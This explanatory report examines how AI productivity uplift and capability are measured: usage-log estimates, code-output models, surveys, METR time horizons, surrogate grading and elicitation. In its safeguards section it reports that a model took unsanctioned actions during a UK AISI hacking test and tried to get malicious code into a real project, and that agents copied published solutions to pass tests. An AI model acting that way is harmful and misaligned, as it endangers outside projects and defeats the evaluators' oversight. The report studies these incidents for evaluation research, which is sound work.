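METR's main criticism is that the estimate is probably too high because of which tasks people bring to Claude. Each O*NET task is a group of many different jobs, and people can shift toward the ones AI speeds up most. One might expect the opposite error, as with uplift on old tasks, because the weights describe work before AI. Suppose a worker spent 10% of the week writing memos before AI. A tenth of that time went on summarizing documents, which AI makes five times as fast, and the rest on memos that require talking to colleagues, where AI doesn't help. If the worker brings only the summaries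 to Claude, the speedup recorded for memos is fivefold. Applying that speedup to all memo writing gives a gain of 0.10 × ln 5, or about 16%, while applying it only to the summaries gives 0.01 × ln 5, or about 1.6%.

Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that people probably use Claude where they expect it to be most useful. This selection on gains inflates the estimate, as in METR's study of its own staff's transcripts.

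Anthropic (2026) revised the estimate in January, using a million conversations and a million records from its API, the service that lets companies build Claude into their own software. The basic method again gave 1.8 percentage points a year. Multiplying each time saving by Claude's success rate on that task reduced this to 1.2 points for conversations and 1.0 for the API. Changing the elasticity of substitution (ε) had about as large an effect. Without the adjustment for success, the estimate was 0.7–0.9 points with ε = 0.5 and 2.2–2.6 with ε = 1.5.

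The revision allows workers to move between O*NET tasks but still assumes a single speedup within each task, so METR's later criticism still applies. Users' choice of tasks also affects the measured success rates. In the API records, success fell to 50% for tasks that would take a person 3.5 hours, while in conversations the trend would reach 50% only at about 19 hours. Users can correct Claude during a conversation, which probably explains part of the difference. But Anthropic also notes that users avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail at, and may give a better model harder work. A model could therefore improve while its success rate in the logs stays the same.

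The mix of work keeps changing after people start using AI. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that coding was continuing to move from conversations to automated use through the API, and that experienced users attempted higher-value tasks. Weights based on one quarter's conversations may therefore soon be out of date.

### From merged code to researcher output

Changes in output can give some evidence about value, because they reflect both how fast people work and what they choose to do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated that this implied about 2.8 times as much research, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

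In Kwa's basic model, research output is

Y = C^β · N^(1−β)

where C is the amount of code, N the amount of other work and β the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. In this model, researchers keep the same share, so if AI helps only with code, N doesn't change. When code increases by a factor of M, output increases by M^β. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, that is √8 = 2.83.

The basic model sets the elasticity of substitution between code and other work to 1. Kwa tried other values and found that they hardly changed the result:

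| Elasticity of substitution | Implied speedup per hour of coding | Share of time on coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

At a low elasticity, researchers would have shifted many hours from coding to other work, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code. At a high elasticity, they would have moved most of their time into coding, so the speedup per hour must be smaller. These two effects nearly cancel. The elasticity can't be zero, because the amount of code could then at most double.

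Kwa acknowledges that this stability is partly luck, since the effects cancel almost exactly when M is near e², or 7.4. If M were 20, the same equations would give uplifts from 3.4 to 5.2 for elasticities between 0.5 and 1.5. The result is much more sensitive to β than to the elasticity. Kwa set β at 0.5 after asking people what seemed reasonable, but the uplift is 1.9 with β = 0.3 and 4.3 with β = 0.7.

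Lines of code may also be a poor measure of output, because code written with AI can be wordier. In METR's first trial, the ten developers who completed issues both with and without AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa uses a central value of 1.83, which reduces the eightfold increase in code per person to 4.4. In a version of the model where AI helps less with high-stakes code, this lowers the uplift from 2.33–2.66 to 1.84–2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than about a factor of two. Code per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times its earlier level between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, when AI was already writing most of it.

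Some of the code may be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to visualize the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. The model partly accounts for this, because each extra line is worth less as code becomes plentiful. But it assumes that researchers stop when more code is no longer worth their time, whereas they may continue because coding with AI is fun.

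Kwa considers an uplift of 2.5 a reasonable central estimate and thinks one below 2 unlikely. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. The formula would then give an uplift of only 1.6.

Chen and Stratton's comparison of firms supports some of Rush's caution. They found a 30% increase in lines of code, which should mean 14% more output by Kwa's formula with β = 0.5, but their estimates rule out a rise of more than 12% in completed issues and projects. Those firms may differ from Anthropic, and the projects may have become larger, but the comparison shows that more code doesn't reliably mean more finished work.

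Kwa's estimate is also of the uplift to researchers, not to the overall pace of research, which depends on computing power too. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to convert an uplift of 2.83 for researchers into one of 2.83^0.55 = 1.77 for AI research and development, which is below Anthropic's threshold of a twofold acceleration.

### Asking workers and AI judges

METR surveyed technical workers about value directly, asking how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. This matches one of Cunningham and Whitfill's definitions of uplift in value. METR also asked how much longer the tasks themselves would have taken without AI, which is closer to uplift on new tasks. The median answer for speed (3 times) was higher than the median answers for value (at most 2 times), as the theory predicts.

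METR had expected a larger gap. It gives the example of an academic who spends 10% of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Uplift on new tasks is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even if the website hardly matters. People's answers about time and value were also noticeably inconsistent. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that they would have produced about half its value in one month without AI.

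The median respondent put the value uplift at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's trial measured a slowdown in the period of the first estimate, though among different people, so respondents may be exaggerating the uplift. If they exaggerate by about the same factor each year, the increase over time may be more informative than the levels.

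A March 2026 poll at Anthropic tried to exclude work that people take on only because they have AI. It asked 130 research staff about their output on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, and the median answer was about four times as much as without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. Its staff are also unusual among people who use AI at work. In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 59% of Anthropic staff said that a task well suited to AI takes a quarter of the time or less with it, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. These percentages don't measure how much of anyone's job consists of such tasks.

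Epoch AI avoided self-reports by having three AI models judge finished work by 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For each pull request, the models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to write exactly the same change without AI. In the second quarter of 2025, contributors produced work estimated to take at least 24 hours without AI on 2% of the days they contributed. A year later, the share was 8%.

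The earlier figure comes from only 101 such days, so it represents about two days. The models ranked the changes by size in mostly the same order, but for the median pull request the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. An error that large could move many days across the 24-hour threshold. Epoch AI describes its result as an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different.

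Judging only the finished code also misses new work that AI creates. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even non-technical staff would need half the work week to read everything their AI agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. This work would not exist without AI, so an uplift estimate should include it in the time the agents' tasks take.

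None of these methods shows which tasks people would have done without AI, so they can't distinguish the value AI adds from how much it speeds up tasks. Cunningham suggests having people list all their tasks and mark the ones they would still do by hand. Cunningham also suggests adding a small chore to each task, such as five minutes of solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots. If someone then drops a task, AI's help with it was worth at most five minutes of their time, even if the task would have taken hours by hand.

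## From short, self-contained tasks to long projects

People also want to give AI work that takes far longer than anything researchers have tested it on. Predictions of how well it would do usually rely on METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human expert time, at which a fitted curve gives an AI system a stated chance of success, usually 50%. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people now commonly use the graph of time horizons against release dates to argue that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. That argument extrapolates from the tested tasks to longer ones, to messier work that depends on context, and to other domains.

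### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They ranged from single steps that take about a second to projects of up to 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. For 21 tasks, the team estimated the length instead.

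AI agents, which are models equipped with software tools, then tried each task about eight times. For each agent, the team fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β come from the fit. At t = h the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The steepness β determines how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of h. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of two seconds in 2019, and OpenAI's o3 had one of about 110 minutes in 2025. The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

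METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour math problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel.

An agent succeeds at about half of tasks as long as its horizon, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, a second attempt would raise the share of tasks it solved at least once from 50% to only 58%, compared with 75% if it had an even chance at every task.

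Some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, according to a January 2026 note by one of the paper's main authors at METR. The author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. Almost all of these tasks would have to be free of faults, since an agent can't score above 98% on a test where 2% of the tasks are impossible.

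### Two curves for longer tasks

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose a long task is a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt, and the risk per minute of human working time never changes. This risk is called the hazard. The chance of success then halves with every additional h hours:

P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

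An agent's time horizon is its half-life, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. A 16-hour task amounts to two eight-hour tasks in a row, so an agent that succeeds at half of eight-hour tasks succeeds at a quarter of 16-hour ones.

For an agent with a two-hour horizon, the two curves give these chances of success:

| Task length | Logistic curve with β = 1 | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
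| 30 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 11% | 0.4% |
| 40 hours | 5% | 0.0001% |

For tasks of up to two hours, the curves differ by at most a few percentage points, which would be hard to detect in a test with a few dozen tasks. For a week's work, the logistic curve gives about a 1 in 20 chance of success, and the constant-hazard curve gives about one in a million. For tasks shorter than the horizon, though, the constant-hazard curve gives the higher chance of success. To succeed at 99% of one-hour tasks, an agent would need a horizon of 69 hours under constant hazard and 99 hours under this logistic curve.

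Ord's model predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it to be a sixth to a quarter as long. In 2026 Ord dropped the hypothesis of a constant hazard and concluded that the hazard falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that the data can't support that conclusion either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern.

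An agent's hazard, the chance that an attempt still going will fail in the next hour, can seem to fall over time when results from easier and harder projects are combined, even if it is constant on each kind. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all projects and eight hours on the other half. About 29% of all attempts fail in the first hour. Of the attempts that survive eight hours, only 9% fail in the ninth, because nearly all attempts at the harder projects have already failed. At 16 hours the average chance of success is 12.5%, but the actual chance is 25% for the easier projects and almost zero for the harder ones.

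Repeating the same task helps reveal such differences. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which repeated runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of sets, compared with the roughly 60% predicted if runs were independent. A company could run an agent several times on a few typical tasks before trusting an average curve.

Both readings assume that the early part of a long task is as hard as the same work done alone. Zhao tested this with chains of arithmetic in which every step uses the previous result. The small open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 573 when the same chain continued to 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96 steps than when it had 48. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Coding projects are very different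 from arithmetic, so the drop may not be the same size for them, but a long project may be harder than its parts done separately.

Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but it rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

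### Running out of long tasks

By early 2026, METR's task suite could no longer precisely measure the time horizons of the best agents. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For its successor, Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the suite had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long people would need for them. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its graph that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

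If an agent succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% lies beyond nearly all the data. Because of this lack of overlap, the estimate of that length depends on the shape assumed for the curve relating success to task length.

METR's assessment *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

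Longer tasks alone can't show what a horizon of months would mean. Most projects of that length involve other people, but the suite that METR described in January had no tasks in which the agent worked with a human over several exchanges. In its January note, METR asked whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project entirely alone or only with the usual feedback from a manager, and concluded that the existing tasks don't determine the answer.

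### Messy work and missing context

Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 factors that make real work messy, such as limited resources, novelty and surroundings that change while the agent works. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. But success rates rose at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

Even the messiest of these tasks had a clear goal and an automatic score, so the comparison covers only part of the range found in real jobs. In follow-up work, METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the result as a whole. In the November assessment, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*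 likewise reports poor performance on open-ended research, but it doesn't settle whether this will hold back AI that improves itself.

An agent's time horizon depends on how well the people used to time the tasks know the project. On a small set of issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5–18 times as long as the maintainers. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times but were worse than the maintainers' times would predict. At those ratios, a task at the limit of an eight-hour horizon would take someone who knows the code between 27 and 96 minutes. METR therefore recommends reading a horizon as the time a new hire or freelancer would need. The developers in Becker and colleagues' trial had worked on their projects for years, so a task that took them an hour could be well beyond an agent with a one-hour horizon.

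The same ratio probably doesn't apply to long projects, because newcomers learn. Suppose a newcomer needs ten hours to understand a codebase and then works as fast as a maintainer. A one-hour fix takes the newcomer 11 times as long, but a 100-hour project takes only 1.1 times as long. An agent that can learn from the code and keep track of what it learns might close the gap in the same way, but we can't tell from short issues whether it does.

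### Other domains

In follow-up work, METR found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software. Horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a graphical program, were 40–100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived images poorly. At that ratio, an agent with a five-hour software horizon would have a horizon of 3–7.5 minutes for visual work. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

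A short stretch of such work can decide whether a project succeeds. Suppose a project requires four hours of coding and ten minutes of visual work, and the agent's horizon is five hours for coding and five minutes for visual work. With β = 1, it completes the coding 56% of the time and the visual work 33% of the time. If the two outcomes are independent, it finishes the project 19% of the time. Halving the amount of coding would raise that to 24%, while removing the visual work would raise it to 56%.

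METR found similar exponential growth in other domains. If horizons for visual work also double every seven months, they would take three to four years to reach the current software level. But task length may be a poor guide to difficulty even within software. On OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark of freelance jobs, a job's price didn't correlate with a model's success rate, even though higher-paying jobs should generally take longer. The January note doesn't explain why.

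### What researchers delegate at OpenAI

Companies' own records cover work that benchmarks leave out. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimated how often agents complete tasks for its researchers without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

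Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). At these rates, the same agent would succeed at 36% of its tasks if one fifth were monitoring and the rest were writing this code, and at 68% if four fifths were monitoring.

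As in Anthropic's usage logs, people chose what to delegate and probably kept many tasks they expected an agent to fail at, so 46% is probably too high for all of the researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks. The mix of delegated tasks also changed between March and October. Part of the rise may have come from people getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate, but the rise may also understate how much agents improved if people gave the better agents harder work.

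An agent that can't finish a task alone can still be useful. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful OpenAI tasks that agents worked on for four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. A researcher might gladly spend five minutes helping an agent with such a task instead of a day doing it unaided. OpenAI's success rates, like benchmark scores, therefore don't measure uplift.

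### The critics' case and METR's reply

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses these company records to challenge the time-horizon graph. Naam estimated METR horizons from models' scores on a general capability index and compared them with the companies' data. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the index implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, while Naam put OpenAI's internal horizon at about 12 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon had also grown much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

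Naam argues that automatic scoring favors clear-cut tasks and leaves out the messiness of real work. METR concedes much of this in its January note. Developers can train models on any task that a program can grade, so a benchmark will overestimate real performance unless its tasks are more realistic than the ones developers train on.

A rough calculation from OpenAI's figures supports part of the criticism. It represents the two task-length bands by their geometric midpoints, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draws a logistic curve through the two success rates for each month.

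| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes is less than a fifth of the 12 hours that METR estimated for Opus 4.6, an older model. But if OpenAI's time estimates are for its own researchers, who know their projects well, the gap may be mostly because METR's estimates are for newcomers. Multiplying the October horizon by METR's ratio of 5–18 gives 11–40 hours for a newcomer. That ratio is too small to explain the 33-fold gap at 80%. The 80% gap is less certain, though, because Naam inferred the METR horizons from the capability index, and the 80% horizons calculated here are far below the two-hour tasks at the bottom of OpenAI's shorter band.

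METR replies that the trend matters more than any single horizon and is much more robust. The increase from two seconds to 110 minutes is 3,300-fold, or 11.7 doublings. If every horizon were ten times too long, the number of doublings would be the same. If only the last were four times too long, there would be 9.7 doublings, and the doubling time would be about a fifth longer. METR (2026) reports that the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days when it enlarged its task suite in January.

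ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined errors in the human times, including those from failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ.

In OpenAI's figures, the calculated horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, which also fits METR's reply. At 80% success, it grew by only about a quarter in seven months, which fits Naam's complaint. A team that checks every result could therefore have gained a lot over that period, while a team that needs reliable results without checking might have noticed little change.

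The long-run trend is also more certain than any recent change in it. A fourfold error equals two doublings, which hardly matters across 11.7 doublings but would cancel out a year in which the horizon doubled twice. Human times for most of METR's longer tasks were estimated rather than measured, so a consistent error in the estimates could make progress in 2025 look faster or slower than it was. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out another consistent error, which would arise if stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks. The pace also depends on the benchmark. For models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days on their own tasks but only about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. They suspect that the people who estimated times for SWE-bench Verified underestimated the easier tasks more than the harder ones, which would make horizons seem to grow faster than they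 did.

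## When the grading or the AI system differs

A study's result can be wrong for the target setting even when its people and tasks match exactly, if the study graded the work differently or used a different AI system. Either difference puts an S node directly on the outcome, and reweighting doesn't correct for it. A time horizon, for example, describes one model with one set of tools and one grading method.

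### When an automatic score can replace the real outcome

A surrogate outcome is a measure that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters, usually because it is cheaper or quicker to collect. Coding benchmarks use automatic tests as a surrogate for a maintainer's decision to accept a patch.

If researchers have both measures for some of the work, they can fit a function f(G, X) that predicts the real outcome Y from the automatic grade G and recorded features X, such as the length of the task. They can then apply f to new work that has only automatic grades. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, give the condition under which this produces the right average in the target:

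E_target[Y − f(G, X)] = 0

The prediction errors on individual patches have to average zero in the target. An uplift estimate compares work done with AI to work done without it, so the errors have to average zero in each.

Suppose a team without AI writes 50 patches a month that pass the tests, and reviewers accept 68% of them, or 34. With AI, the team writes 80 that pass, but reviewers accept only 40%, or 32. Passing patches have risen by 60% while accepted patches have fallen by 6%. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. It can happen even though passing the tests is a good sign whether or not the team uses AI, because AI also affects code quality in ways the tests don't detect.

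### What maintainers accept

The team is invented, but METR's March 2026 study of 296 AI patches found a similar difference. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed patches by five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. They accepted an even smaller share of the AI patches that had passed the same tests. METR cautions against comparing the two rates directly, because the human patches were the product of discussion and revision.

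To allow for the maintainers' strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so an acceptance rate of 34% counts as 50%. Acceptance averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic score with this adjustment and 35 points below without it. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches about as often as good human ones. If their verdicts are less consistent on borderline patches, and AI writes more of those, the true gap is smaller than 24 points.

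The agents also had no chance to revise their patches, so the 24 points apply to first drafts. A company whose developers send faulty patches back to the agent would need the acceptance rate after revision, which nobody measured.

The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12. The gap seemed to shrink in scikit-learn.

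Even if the gap did grow in points, that wouldn't prove the tests were becoming less reliable. If maintainers always accept half of the patches that pass, the gap is 20 points at a score of 40% and 35 points at a score of 70%. An analyst correcting a new model's score of 80% therefore has to choose between subtracting 24 points, which gives 56%, and halving it, which gives 40%, and METR's data aren't enough to determine which is right.

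METR's *Research Update*, an earlier and much smaller study, found faults that the tests missed. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two of the projects in Becker and colleagues' trial and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches and judged none ready to merge, including the four that had passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. These faults were about as common in patches that passed as in those that failed, which suggests that passing the tests was a poor guide to whether a patch had them, although four patches are too few to be sure.

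A patch that isn't ready to merge may still save time. METR estimated that the passing patches needed another 26 minutes of work on average, while the maintainers had taken 1.3 hours (78 minutes) per issue to do all the work themselves. If reading a patch took 15 minutes, a developer would spend 41 minutes instead of 78. This saving is hard to reconcile with the slowdown in the trial, which drew on the same projects. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that METR's reviewers could compare each patch with the finished human solution, which makes faults easier to find. The failing patches also needed more repair, and a developer can't know in advance which kind the agent will produce.

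Both projects are large and have strict standards. A team writing a quick internal script may care only whether the code works, and for that team the tests are a much better surrogate.

### Tests that reject good work

Automatic grading can also make a model look worse than it is. METR's maintainers reviewed a few patches that had failed the tests and found a valid one for only one of 27 issues. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports far more problems with SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer coding tasks. An AI-assisted review judged 27% of its 731 public tasks to be broken, and a separate review by experienced engineers put the share at 34%.

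Some tests require details that the instructions never mentioned, so they reject patches that follow the instructions fully. Other tests check too little and pass incomplete work. These errors push scores in opposite directions, so the share of broken tasks doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low overall. But if 30% of tasks are broken, a model can score at most 70% without passing any of them. The best models reached 80.3%, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

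### Correcting a cheap grader with human judgments

A small set of human judgments can correct the average of a biased grader. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 patches and 700 of them pass the tests. Maintainers review a random 40 of the passing patches and accept 22 (55%). They also review a random 20 of the failing ones and accept one (5%). The estimated acceptance rate for all 1,000 patches is

0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × 5 = 40%

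with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. If the maintainers had ignored the tests and reviewed 60 patches at random, the margin would have been about 12 points. The tests add little here because a pass is only slightly better than a coin toss as a predictor of acceptance. Zhang and colleagues' estimator, described earlier, gains more from a cheap grader because its ratings track expert grades more closely.

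Landesberg and Narayan tested a correction of this general type on 4,961 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. An inexpensive AI judge scored the answers of five systems, and GPT-5, a more expensive model, supplied the trusted grades. With trusted grades for 5% of the answers, the method ranked pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time at a fourteenth of the cost. Confidence intervals based on the judge's uncorrected scores missed the true average in all 50 repetitions, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Since the trusted grades came from another AI, the experiment doesn't show how well either grader agrees with people.

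A correction fitted to one system may fail on the next. Suppose a new agent passes the tests on 800 of 1,000 patches. The old correction assumes that maintainers accept 55% of passing patches and 5% of failing ones, which gives an acceptance rate of 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 5 = 45%. But developers may have trained the new agent to pass tests of this kind, and maintainers might accept only 45% of its passing patches. The true rate would then be 37%, which is three points below the old system's 40%, even though the corrected score is five points above it.

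Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend an audit: evaluators collect a few trusted grades for each new system and check that the average error is still zero. Their audit flagged a system they had instructed to be unhelpful, whose corrected score was far too high. Smaller errors are harder to detect. If maintainers reviewed 40 of the new agent's patches, the eight-point error would be about as large as the statistical noise, so the audit would usually miss it.

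It may be better to use the same reviews to fit a new correction. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied AI judges that state how likely an answer is to be correct. They moved corrections between eight kinds of task, such as mathematics and summarization. A correction fitted to 16 answers from the new task did harm in 9% of cases, versus 34% for one carried over from the old task. Their formal test for a failed correction had only a 13% chance of detecting one, even with 1,024 graded answers.

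Each kind of task had only 40 items, and most of the judges were small open models, so stronger graders may do better. Afrin and Shihab also proved more generally that no method can guarantee a good correction from ungraded answers without assumptions about how the judge's scores relate to correctness in the new task. Someone therefore has to grade at least part of the target's work.

### Tools and token budgets

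Elicitation means choosing a model's scaffold, tools and token limit (how much text it may process) so that it performs as well as it can. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected examples of how much these choices matter. In some evaluations, tool-use errors accounted for at least half of the failed tasks, and supplying a missing tool often raised performance by more than 10%.

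Token budgets matter just as much in some fields. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests of hacking agents whose performance kept rising in proportion to the logarithm of the tokens they used. Suppose an agent succeeds at 30% of tasks with a million tokens and gains ten percentage points with every tenfold increase. A company that allows a million tokens per task gets 30%, and an attacker who pays for 100 million gets 50%. An evaluator who reports only the 40% at ten million gives both the wrong number. If the evaluator reports results at several budgets, readers can look up the result for their own case, as long as it falls within the range tested.

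Other features of a test raise scores in ways that won't recur in deployment. Agents have found blog posts containing the solutions to hacking challenges, and have copied bug fixes from a later version of the same project. They couldn't do this with a company's unsolved bugs, which have no published answers.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators should read agents' logs, because a pass or fail result alone can hide flaws in the test and errors by the agent. In the logs from τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents serve simulated airline customers, they found that faulty and ambiguous tasks had led the benchmark to understate by nearly 50% how often the best agents succeeded on all five attempts. They also found errors that the score didn't reflect and that would probably be disastrous at a real airline. Logs can explain why an agent failed, but evaluators still need a new run to predict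 how it would perform with a tool it didn't have.

### Safeguards and new versions

Many AI products include safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with cyberattacks. If evaluators leave the safeguards on, refusals count as failures, and the score understates what the model could do for someone who gets around them. Testing with the safeguards off overstates what ordinary users can get from the product.

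In July 2026, for example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project during a simulated hacking exercise at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. According to its *Incident Report*, such tests deliberately allow open internet access and disable some safety filters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

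That is 21% of runs, but the model ran without its usual filters and had been told to hack something. In an analysis of similar incidents, Anthropic argued that such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use and that the safeguards in its products would add protection. This is plausible, but estimating the rate for the deployed product would require data on how often the safeguards stop such actions and how often customers set comparable tasks.

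Results for one version of a model can be a poor guide to the next, even when both come from the same company. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's technical report on the incident, ran eight models through simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in more than half of its runs, but its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in fewer than 1%. Among OpenAI's models, attempts became more common from one version to the next.

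Trials with human participants are slow to repeat, so evaluators may test a new model alone and assume that its users gain in proportion to its improvement.

### A model alone and a model with a user

That assumption failed badly in a large medical experiment. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read a description of a patient, decided what the patient should do (from staying at home to calling an ambulance), and listed conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to consult one of three chatbots or to use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

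When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those participants' odds. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of what to do. Access to a chatbot therefore had negative uplift on the first outcome and no uplift that the study could detect on the second.

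The conversations show where the models' knowledge got lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
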